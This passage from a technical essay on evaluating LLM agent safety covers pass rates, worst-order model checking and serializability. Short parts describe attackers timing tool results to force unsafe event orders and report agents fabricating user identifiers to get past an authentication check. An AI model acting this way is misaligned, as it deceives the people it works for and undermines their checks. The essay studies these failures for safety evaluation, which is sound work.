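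The plan is certain to reach its goal only if the environment is fair, meaning that any action the agent repeats forever produces each of its possible effects again and again. A bank that keeps refusing or an attacker who blocks every request would break this assumption. Even in a fair environment, the plan can take many requests to succeed. If each request has an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 37% chance that 100 requests all fail.

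AG EF r also permits harm before the recovery. An agent could make a forbidden payment in every run and still satisfy the formula, as long as the company could always recall the money. Recalling the money doesn't undo the violation of the safety rule, so the requirement can supplement that rule but not replace it. The evaluator also has to check who controls the recovery, since a path that depends on a forger returning the money satisfies the formula too.

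A single transcript cannot show that AG EF r holds, because the requirement concerns continuations that did not happen. An evaluator can restore a saved state, such as the moment after a forbidden payment, and let the live agent continue from there several times. One recovery shows that recovery is possible from that state, but the evaluator still needs a recovery from every other reachable state or an argument that covers it.

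## Passing on sampled runs

Most agent benchmarks use some form of the sampled criterion. The evaluator runs each task several times and reports how often the agent succeeds. A rate is more useful than a single safe run, because a company can use it to predict how many payments will go wrong. But the prediction holds only if each order of events is as common in deployment as in the test.

### What a pass rate estimates

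Let μ(s) be the probability that the test setup produces schedule s. Let f(s) be the probability of an unsafe outcome under s, averaged over the model's random choices. If the schedule does not depend on those choices, the share of unsafe runs is an estimate of

Σ over s ∈ S of μ(s) · f(s)

The worst-order failure probability is the largest f(s), however small μ(s) is.

For the invoice agent that follows its check 99% of the time, f is 0.01 in R-C-P (revoke, check, pay), zero in C-P-R and 0.99 in C-R-P. A test bench that produces R-C-P and C-P-R equally often, and never C-R-P, gives an unsafe rate of 0.5%. A bench that produces all three orders equally often gives 33%. More runs make each bench's estimate of its own rate more precise, but they don't close the gap between the two rates.

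### Succeeding every time

A company that pays many invoices needs a long series of safe runs. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that is safe in 99.9% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an unsafe one.

An evaluator with c successes in n recorded runs can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

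C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Ten runs contain 45 groups of eight, and only one of them consists entirely of successes. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that interpretation. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. With ten runs, the formula can give only four values: 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for fewer. These values average out to the true chance over many repeated tests, so the formula works better for an average over many tasks than for a single task.

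The same coarseness affects one of their experiments, in which a customer-support agent attempted each task 16 times with each of several simulated personalities. On a task about refund eligibility, pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50% depending on the personality. One failure in 16 runs gives 50%, and two failures give 23%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares pass^k with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A run passed only if the final records matched the correct ones, with no missing or extra changes. A few tasks also had requirements for the agent's last message.

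| Model | Average success rate | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate. But Astra passed most tasks either every time or never, while Kimi-K3 passed nearly every task at least once and few every time. Kimi-K3 is better if the operator can recognise and discard failed attempts, and Astra is better if every attempt has consequences.

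Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.60% and a pass@20 of 93.89% for Kimi-K3. They calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method overestimates pass^20 on average. For example, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs scores 36%, although its only group of 20 runs contains a failure. For Kimi-K3, the group-counting formula gives 68 out of 507 tasks, or 13.4%.

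Not all of these failures are unsafe, because a run also fails if the agent leaves out a required change or a technical error stops it. A safety evaluator would therefore have to grade harmful changes separately.

### More runs or more tasks

An average over tasks can hide a task that always goes wrong. If an agent is safe in every run of 99 tasks and unsafe in every run of the hundredth, its average safety rate is still 99%.

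Differences between tasks also affect pass^k. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded in 43.5% of runs and passed 29.2% of the tasks all three times. If every task had the same 43.5% chance of success, the agent would have passed only about 8% of them all three times. The actual figure was higher because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were nearly impossible. An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

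Milletarì and Kundu provide a formula that separates chance in individual runs from differences between tasks. Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a large population and runs each one N times. Let ρ be the agent's success probability on a task, and τ² the variance of ρ across tasks. The variance of the average success rate is then

τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(MN)

Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the term that contains N. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the formula gives 7.3. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would lower the standard error only to about 7.1. If the evaluator only wants the average for those 20 tasks, τ²/M drops out and extra runs are more useful.

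Test conditions raise the same problem. A hundred runs on one machine in one afternoon provide a hundred samples of the model's choices, but little more than one sample of the timing if the machine's load hardly changes. Splitting those runs evenly across ten machines under different loads would give better evidence about timing.

### How much a clean test proves

If every run of a task succeeds, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not prove the agent always succeeds. The evaluator needs an upper limit on the failure rate instead.

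Suppose the colleague revokes the vendor's approval at a random moment within an hour, and 2 seconds pass between the agent's check and its payment. The revocation falls in that gap with probability q = 2/3,600, or 1 in 1,800. An agent that makes no mistakes is unsafe in exactly those runs. A test of 100 runs then includes no unsafe runs with probability (1 − 1/1,800)¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

To find an upper limit, the evaluator asks which values of q would make a clean test unlikely. The probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, the evaluator rules out any q for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is therefore the value at which

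e^(−qn) = 0.05

qn = ln 20 ≈ 3

q ≈ 3/n

Under the 3/n rule, an evaluator needs about 5,400 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is no more than 1 in 1,800. The table assumes that the company handles 10,000 such tasks a day.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the unsafe rate | Unsafe payments a day at that limit | Chance that an agent with q = 1/1,800 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
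| 100 | 3% | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 57% |
| 5,400 | 0.056% | 5 or 6 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | almost zero |

Even after 5,400 clean runs, the evaluator cannot rule out five or six unsafe payments a day.

A clean test of this size also provides little evidence about the dangerous order, because on average only three of the 5,400 runs have the revocation in the gap. An evaluator who suspects that C-R-P is unsafe can learn more by forcing that order in 30 runs. If all 30 are safe, the upper limit on the failure probability in that order is about 10%.

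### Orders that the test machine never produces

The calculation assumes that the revocation happens at a random time, but timing on a test bench is often regular. Suppose a script revokes the approval 10 seconds into each run, while the agent checks after 3 seconds and pays after 5. Every run on the same idle machine would then have the order C-P-R, no matter how many runs were sampled. In deployment, a busy model server might take 8 seconds between check and payment instead of 2. The payment would then come after 11 seconds, and the order would be C-R-P. The evaluator can avoid this problem by randomising the delays.

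A race condition that ordinary operation had never exposed contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003. The blackout cut off power to 50 million people, contributed to at least 11 deaths and cost an estimated $6 billion, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008). The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault, which was in the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Two processes wrote to the same data structure at the same time and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The operators received no alarms while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. The official investigation mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, training and tree trimming, but it also listed the silent alarm failure as a direct cause.

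The processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. Mike Unum of GE Energy, which made the software, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. To reproduce the fault, engineers had to insert delays into the code while feeding in alarms.

By the 3/n rule, three million hours without a failure put an upper bound of about one per million hours on the failure rate. More than 100 utilities used the software. If each ran one copy around the clock, that rate would still allow almost one failure a year across all of them. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in those hours, and the day of the blackout had an unusual combination of events and alarms.

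An unusual delay triggered another such fault in October 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The failure happened in four steps.

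1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then met unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up of old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and with it every address for the service in that region.

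Customers in the region had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and related faults in other services lasted into the following afternoon.

As in C-R-P, the program acted on an outdated check. An Enactor normally finishes before its check becomes outdated. The invoice agent's gap can also widen under load, so a test with no failures under light load doesn't rule out a high failure rate under heavy load.

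### Testing for very rare failures

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates that aircraft and nuclear plants require. If a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, one that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years, on average, with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

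Reaching a very high reliability standard can still require an impractical amount of testing when developers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that evidence can justify only "relatively modest" reliability levels.

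Backup systems don't solve the problem either. If two systems each fail once in 1,800 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together only about once in 3.2 million runs, but Butler and Finelli point out that tests can't establish independence at such low rates. Invoice agents, for example, could fail together because a second agent that reads the approval at the same moment as the first also sees "approved" and accepts the same bad payment.

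Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure at the one-in-a-billion standard is only 16 days. Agents benefit only in part, because a tester can skip the idle time between invoices but the model still needs its usual time to produce each answer.

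Agents can also run in parallel, and many companies would accept a much higher failure rate than an aircraft maker would. Suppose a test run takes two minutes and costs ten cents, and the evaluator can run 1,000 at once. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or about four days and $300,000. Showing that it is no higher than one in a billion takes 11 years and $300 million. The developer would probably replace the model long before the longer test ended, and the old model's results don't automatically apply to the new one.

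### Which orders agent benchmarks produce

In most agent benchmarks, an event like the revocation cannot happen between an agent's check and its payment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) notes that the environment in these benchmarks changes only when the agent acts. In VendingBench, a simulated vending-machine business, time also advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), a paper on the platform behind Gaia2, explains that all new events in VendingBench arrive together each simulated morning.

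Thinkingbox has the same limitation. Every run has its own copy of the records, and only the agent can change them, so no colleague can revoke anything. The 20 runs of a task differ in the model's choices and the wording of the simulated user's replies. A model could pass all 20 runs of a payment task and still pay after every revocation that falls in the gap.

Gaia2 is an exception. It has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with apps such as email, chat, calendar and shopping. The simulated clock keeps running while the model writes its answer, and events occur at fixed times or at set intervals after other events. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a calendar entry if a friend suggests another time for a property viewing. The harness adds notifications to the prompt just before each model call. If an event happens while the model is writing an action, the notification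 reaches the model only after the harness has carried out that action, so C-R-P can occur.

The clock runs while the model answers, so the model's speed affects the order of actions and events. In the same scenario, a fast model may act before an event and a slow one after it. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score of the models that Froger and colleagues tested, but it failed on time-sensitive tasks. A Gaia2 score therefore reflects both the quality of a model's decisions and the order that results from its speed. Speed would also affect the order in deployment.

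Gaia2 still covers only some of the event orders a deployed agent might meet. Its standard harness runs one tool call per step, so two calls from the same agent never overlap. Froger and colleagues also tried parallel calls, which saved time and tokens but did not improve performance. If a model provider has an outage, the harness pauses the clock and then advances it only by the time the model would normally have taken. This makes the scores fairer but removes the kind of unusual delay that caused the AWS failure.

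Each scenario also runs only three times. The 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few runs, and the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. An agent that fails in more than half of all runs could therefore still pass all three. The platform logs every event, so an evaluator could at least count how often each order occurred and publish the counts with the score.

### When sampling is the right test

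Sampling suits a company that wants to estimate its expected loss, which is the unsafe rate multiplied by the number of tasks and the average cost of an unsafe run. At 10,000 tasks a day and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,800, the company makes between five and six unsafe payments a day. If it can recall each one for a $20 fee, it loses about $110 a day and may decide that a fix isn't worth the cost. If each payment is an unrecoverable $50,000, it loses about $280,000 a day. The agent fails the every-order criterion in both cases, as would an agent whose unsafe order occurs once a century.

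The company can set its acceptable rate in the same way. If it can tolerate losing $500 a day and each recall costs $20, it can accept 25 unsafe payments in 10,000, or 0.25%. By the 3/n rule, 1,200 clean runs are enough to support that rate, provided the test reproduces the mix of orders in deployment.

Sampling also needs no model of the system. An evaluator who lists the reachable schedules can overlook one, but runs on real traffic include orders that nobody thought of, as often as they occur. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring failure rates is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore considers measuring them possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

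Frequent failures are the easiest to measure. An agent that is unsafe in 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. Rare failures are also manageable if the company can reverse them, because it can then use deployment as a test. At 10,000 tasks a day, the 1-in-1,800 fault has a 99.6% chance of appearing on the first day, and deployment tests the agent on the event orders that occur in real use. But the company will notice the fault only if it records when each revocation and payment takes effect.

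## Passing only if every order is safe

An agent fails the every-order criterion if any order is unsafe, however rare. The rule is this strict mainly because the agent and the people running it don't control events such as revocations or network delays, so events in deployment may not happen in the orders that were safe in testing.

Rare orders also turn up in large deployments. If a dangerous order has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run and a company handles 10,000 tasks a day, it will occur about once every 100 days, with a 97% chance of occurring at least once in a year.

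An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools can make a rare, dangerous order common by delaying that tool's result until the order occurs. Reordering genuine results is enough to make some models switch from never choosing an option to always choosing it.

### How many orders there are

If n tool results can arrive in any order, there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Four results can arrive in 24 orders, and ten can arrive in 3,628,800.

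When several agents work side by side, each agent's own steps stay in sequence, but other agents' steps can fall between them. For k agents with n₁, …, nₖ steps, the number of interleavings is

(n₁ + … + nₖ)! / (n₁! × … × nₖ!)

In the invoice example, the agent has two steps and the colleague has one, which gives 3!/(2! × 1!) = 3 orders. Three agents with ten steps each have 30!/(10!)³ orders, or about 5.55 trillion. At a thousand runs a second, trying them all would take about 176 years. These formulas assume that every step takes effect at a single moment and that no lock or barrier rules out any order.

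There can be far fewer states than orders. If all that matters is how many steps each agent has completed, three agents with ten steps each have only 11³ = 1,331 possible states, so an evaluator can work through those instead of listing trillions of orders. This shortcut helps less with language models, because two orders can leave the same database but different prompts. The model may then act differently, so the evaluator can't treat the two as the same state.

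### The objection from random sampling

Read literally, the every-order criterion requires a safe outcome for every random choice the model could make. But a model that samples its output gives almost every possible text some probability, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. Suppose a forbidden payment request is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a chance of one in 10,000. The whole request then has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. It will almost certainly never occur, but because it is possible, the criterion fails a careful agent just as it fails a reckless one.

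This objection is correct for any agent whose safety depends on what the model writes, but it doesn't apply if the surrounding software makes the harm impossible. For example, if the payment service checks the approval and pays in one indivisible step, no model output can cause a forbidden payment, so the agent passes even the literal test.

For other agents, the evaluator can treat the schedule as a choice and the sampling as chance, and require the worst-order failure probability to stay at or below a small limit ε:

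max over s ∈ S of Pr[not Safe(s, ω)] ≤ ε

This requirement still covers every order, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ no longer decides the result.

It makes sense to treat the model's randomness and the order of events differently. An evaluator can estimate the model's probabilities by running it many times on the same prompt, and those estimates still hold in deployment if the model, prompt and settings stay the same. How often each order occurs depends on server load, colleagues' habits and possibly an attacker, all of which can change after the test.

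The bound holds however they change. Let μ(s) be the probability of schedule s in deployment and f(s) the probability of harm under it. If f(s) ≤ ε for every s, then

Σ over s ∈ S of μ(s) · f(s) ≤ ε

whatever the values of μ(s). With ε at one in a million and 10,000 tasks a day, the company can expect at most one unsafe run every 100 days, even if every run has the worst order. A sampled pass rate gives no such assurance.

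Computer scientists already judge randomised protocols this way. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse a protocol for a ring of processes, some of which hold a token. When the scheduler activates a process with a token, the process passes it left or right at random. Tokens that meet merge, and the aim is to end up with one. Two tokens could move round the ring forever without meeting, so the protocol would fail a test that required success in every run. But the researchers found that, under every scheduler, such runs have probability zero and the protocol reaches a single token with probability 1.

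### Calculating the worst order

The formula comes from probabilistic model checking, a method for calculating such probabilities from a mathematical model of a system. The model is a Markov decision process, in which a scheduler picks each action and the action's result is random.

For an agent, the scheduler's actions are the events that could take effect next, such as the delivery of a tool result or a revocation. A model call is also an action, and its possible next states correspond to the model's possible outputs.

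Each scheduler gives the system a definite probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the worst case is the largest of these probabilities. The model checker PRISM calculates this maximum with the query `Pmax=? [ F "error" ]`, where F means "at some point", according to its manual page *Adversaries*. A requirement can then set a limit on the maximum. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Parker, an airbag's maximum probability of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds must be at most one in a million.

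The calculation works backwards from the final states. Let x(z) be the worst-case probability of harm from state z, and let δ(z, a, z′) be the probability that action a leads from z to z′.

- x(z) = 1 if z is unsafe.
- x(z) = 0 if no unsafe state can follow z.
- Otherwise, x(z) = max over a of Σ over z′ of δ(z, a, z′) · x(z′).

If the system can return to an earlier state, these equations may have several solutions, and the smallest is the correct one.

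Suppose the invoice agent always pays when its check returns "approved", and pays by mistake 1% of the time when the check returns "revoked".

| State | What can happen next | Worst-case probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague has revoked the approval, and the agent has not yet checked | The agent reads "revoked" and pays 1% of the time | 0.01 |
| The agent has read "approved" and not yet paid | Payment first gives 0; revocation first gives 1 | 1 |
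| Start | Revocation first gives 0.01; check first gives 1 | 1 |

The worst-order failure probability is 1, so the agent fails at any useful limit. If the payment system locks the vendor's record from the check until the payment, the revocation can no longer happen between the two. The failure probability then drops to 0 in the second row and 0.01 in the third, so the agent passes with a limit of 2% but fails with a limit of 0.1%.

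PRISM can also output a scheduler that produces the maximum. Without the lock, that scheduler runs the agent's check first, then the revocation of the approval, then the payment. A developer can use this order to reproduce the fault.

For large systems, tools often start with zeros and apply the equations repeatedly until the numbers hardly change. Forejt and colleagues show that this method can stop too early. In one of their examples, stopping once the changes were below 0.001 gave about 0.7485 instead of the true maximum of 0.75. The numbers approach the maximum from below, so stopping early makes a system look safer than it is.

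### Estimating the model's share

For a real agent, the evaluator estimates a figure like the 1% in this example from repeated runs. Statistical model checking automates this by running a simulation as many times as the desired accuracy requires. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, used it on a simulated neighbourhood in which a language model made one resident's judgments about its neighbours. But the result is an average over everything that varies at random in the simulation, so to find a worst order, the evaluator has to fix one order at a time and estimate its failure probability.

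By the 3/n rule, about 300 clean runs of each order are enough for a limit of 1%, because an agent that exceeds the limit in any order has less than a 5% chance of passing. Testing every order of four parallel results therefore takes 7,200 runs, and testing every order of ten takes more than a billion.

The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time in every order has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in 7,200 runs. To accept such an agent, an evaluator has to allow a few failures per order and do more runs.

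### What the scheduler can react to

A fixed scheduler sets the order of events before the run begins. A reactive scheduler can choose the next event after the agent produces an output. The worst case can be much higher with a reactive scheduler.

Suppose ten approved vendors offer the same price. The agent checks all ten, picks one at random and pays it. The purchasing department is due to revoke all ten approvals that day, and exactly one revocation falls between the check and the payment. If the order of revocations is fixed in advance, the agent pays the revoked vendor with probability 1/10, so the worst-order failure probability is 0.1. A reactive scheduler can wait for the agent's pick and revoke that vendor first, which raises the probability to 1.

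A scheduler can be reactive even when no attacker controls it. A payment service may take longer to process large payments, so the amount the agent requests affects when the result arrives. A colleague may notice the forged bank details in the agent's draft payment and revoke the approval. An attacker who operates one of the tools can also read the requests sent to it and time the replies accordingly. The attacker in *ChronosAttack* used an order fixed in advance, so an attacker who could react might do more damage.

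The usual mathematical definition allows the most informed scheduler possible. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for example, lets the scheduler's choice depend on the whole history of states and actions. According to PRISM's manual, a memoryless scheduler, which always makes the same choice in the same state, is enough to reach the maximum. Such a scheduler can still be reactive. In the vendor example, the state includes the agent's pick, so the scheduler can revoke the right approval without remembering earlier steps.

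A scheduler with full information may react to things that nobody could observe in practice, such as the model's private reasoning. An agent that passes against it also passes against every less informed scheduler, but a failure may be a false alarm. Limiting the scheduler's information would make the test more realistic but can make the calculation much harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules, cites a related result that no algorithm can decide in every case what a group of agents can force to happen if the agents remember everything but can't observe each other's states.

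### Verifiers that let the model do anything

Some verification tools assume that the language model could take any available option at any point, regardless of how likely each option is. A pass then means that every order is safe, at least in the system as the tool represents it.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents written as graphs, with steps as nodes and permitted transitions as edges. The tool extracts the graph from any of four popular frameworks. It turns each safety rule into a small automaton, a machine that reads the steps in sequence and enters a violation state if they break the rule. It then searches every reachable combination of a node and an automaton state. If it finds a violation, it prints a path that leads to it.

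Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds nothing, no path through the graph breaks the rule. They tested 15 rules on 18 workflows they had written and compared the search with ten random traces per workflow. For the two main types of rule, the search found every violation that appeared in the traces. It also found one that the traces had missed, an email draft with no human review after it. A single case from purpose-built workflows is weak evidence of how often sampling misses an unsafe path.

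The proof covers less than the every-order criterion in two ways. A path follows one edge at a time, so when a workflow splits into parallel branches, no path contains steps from both, and faults that depend on how the branches interleave can't appear. Outside events are also missing unless somebody adds them to the graph. For example, the invoice workflow would pass a rule that every payment must come after a check, even though C-R-P would still be possible.

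The proof also depends on how the rule is worded. One sample rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval between one deployment and the next, so a workflow that deploys software once and never gets approval doesn't break it.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) describes the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. Its formal definition requires all possible traces to satisfy every rule, but in the experiments Fang checked for violations only in recordings of an agent's runs on 15 scenarios. A recording contains only the choices the model made in that run, so this is a form of the sampled criterion. The most accurate version of the tool missed 13% of the violations.

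An arbitrary chooser can be much too strict, as the invoice agent with the 1% error shows.

| Payment system | Worst-order failure probability with the 1% error | Verdict if the model may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 1 | unsafe |
| Lock from check to payment | 0.01 | unsafe |
| Service checks and pays in one indivisible step | 0 | safe |

With the lock, the model could still pay after reading "revoked". The verifier therefore rejects the agent, even if the model would make this mistake only once in a billion runs. But a pass doesn't depend on the model. The indivisible payment step prevents forbidden payments even if the developer switches to a worse model or an attacker takes over the prompt.

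*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a much stronger assumption, that the language model always makes the same choice in the same state. It asks the model what it would do in each state and builds those answers into the system. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of reaching the states named in the safety rule. The language model's answers settle every open choice, so there is no scheduler left to vary, and the result applies to that model and those prompts. Querying the language model takes most of the running time.

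Few tools combine a model's measured probabilities with an open choice of schedule. ProbGuard is the only one of the 38 studies in Dantas and colleagues' survey that used probabilistic methods. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. A Markov chain has probabilities but no open choices, so ProbGuard's predictions reflect the mix of orders in the recordings. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, which is not among the 38 studies and learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs.

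Scale is another obstacle. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The two studies of multi-agent systems in the survey both merged the agents into one sequential machine instead of modelling them as concurrent.

### Orders that cannot happen

The every-order criterion covers only reachable schedules, so it shouldn't reject systems for events that never occur, which is a common complaint about worst-case tests. But a verifier's model of the system may include impossible orders. Suppose a workflow sends invoices above $10,000 to a manager and pays smaller ones directly. Xavier and colleagues' tool doesn't yet account for conditions like the $10,000 threshold, so it could report a path on which a large invoice skips the manager. They did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

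Each reported violation includes a specific order of events that the developer can examine. If a lock, a barrier or a condition in the code prevents that order, the evaluator adds that mechanism to the model and repeats the calculation.

An order stays in the model even if it is unlikely, but when there is good evidence about how often an event occurs, the evaluator can treat its timing as random. If one revocation happens at a random moment in an eight-hour day and the gap is 1.7 seconds, the agent that never errs fails about once in 17,000 runs, so it passes if the limit is one in 10,000. This verdict depends on the short gap and on the assumption that the colleague revokes at a random moment. It no longer holds if the payment waits an hour for a signature, or if a forger can influence when the revocation happens.

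### An agent that does nothing

An agent that never pays anybody has a worst-order failure probability of zero, so a developer could pass by making the agent useless. Weaker criteria have the same problem, but a stricter safety test gives the developer more reason to take this way out. The evaluator can prevent it by adding a second requirement:

min over s ∈ S of Pr[Correct(s, ω)] ≥ u

Here "correct" means that the agent pays if the approval stands and withholds the payment if it doesn't, and u is the lowest acceptable probability of being correct. The agent that never pays scores zero in C-P-R, so it fails for any u above zero. With the lock in place, the agent with the 1% error scores 0.99 in R-C-P and 1 in C-P-R, so it passes if u is 0.95.

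The second requirement, usefulness, should cover only schedules that deliver each result within some time limit. Otherwise, a scheduler that never delivered the result of the check would stop every agent from paying, and all of them would score zero in C-P-R. The safety requirement should still cover every schedule.

Forejt and colleagues met the same problem when they looked for the most energy-efficient way to control a disk drive. Leaving the drive asleep and ignoring every request used the least energy. They ruled this out by requiring the drive to wake up when its queue was full. In a further analysis, they limited the average queue length and the number of lost requests. Tightening the queue limit from 0.9 to 0.8 and the lost-request limit from 100 to 80 raised the minimum energy use by 14%.

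Some agent evaluations already score safety and helpfulness separately. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses ToolEmu, a framework that gives each trajectory a score for each. Fang counts how many safe runs a verifier leaves uninterrupted, so a verifier that flagged every run would catch all violations but score zero on this measure.

Dantas and colleagues recommend the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In a τ-bench study they describe, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two small open models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked a direct route, the agents often made up user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and then got stuck.

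Safety rules don't always lower task completion. Dantas and colleagues also report on Agent-C, a system that checks rules about the sequence of actions while the model is still writing a tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted one instead. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

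## Comparing a concurrent run with one-at-a-time runs

All three criteria require a written definition of what counts as safe. A company running several agents on its servers may not have a rule for every bad result the agents could produce together. It can still check whether the agents left the servers in a state they could have reached by taking turns in some order. A run that meets this standard is called serializable. The lost update did not meet it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes serializability as the usual test of correctness when several programs use the same data.

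### For every run there is a serial order

Let σ be a serial order of the tasks, and let ω′ be the model's random choices in a serial run. The standard is then

∀ s ∈ S, ∀ ω, ∃ σ, ∃ ω′: Result(s, ω) = Result(σ, ω′)

The formula contains "there is", as the one-safe-path criterion does, but it is much stricter. The one-safe-path criterion requires only one good run. Here every concurrent run has to match at least one serial order, and the evaluator can choose only which order to compare it with. Two tasks have two serial orders, so the system fails if even one concurrent run matches neither.

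The evaluator has to compare each run with the results that serial runs normally produce. Taken literally, the formula would accept almost any result, because a model that samples its output could produce almost anything in a serial run. The results need not be identical, since two correct runs may word the same file differently. For each pair of tasks, the tests in *CoAgent* use handwritten conditions that the final state must meet to count as the result of running the tasks in one order or the other.

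### A canary with the wrong image

*CoAgent* reports a run on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines. Each service has a deployment, which specifies a software image (a packaged version of the program) and how many copies to run. A faulty update has put the wrong image on three services, including one called geo. Agent A has to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B has to copy geo's current image into a canary, a trial deployment that will later take a small share of live traffic.

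| Time (seconds) | Event | Image on geo | Image on the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update takes effect | bad | – |
| before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | bad | – |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | bad | – |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments on its list | good | bad |

Both agents report success. The canary runs no copies yet, so nothing raises an alarm until the next release sends customers to the bad image.

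Running the agents one at a time would have worked in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found four deployments to repair, including the canary. An evaluator who tests each agent alone, or one after the other, will therefore never find this fault, no matter how many times they repeat the tests.

Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. Giving each agent its own copy of the data can fail in the same way. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), one coding agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so their changes merge without a conflict, but the program now refers to a definition that no longer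 exists.

*CoAgent* argues that no stronger model would have acted differently in the canary run, because each step was correct when the agent took it. That claim is slightly too strong. A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided it was outside the task. A more thorough model might have looked at the canary's image. But if B had created the canary after that check, A could not have found it.

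### Finding the contradiction in a trace

Comparing a run with every serial order is laborious, so database engineers usually apply a stricter test called conflict serializability. They draw a precedence graph with one node for each task and an arrow from one task to another if the first must come earlier in any matching serial order. Three situations produce an arrow:

- If a task reads a value that another task wrote, the writer comes first.
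- If two tasks write the same object, the earlier writer comes first.
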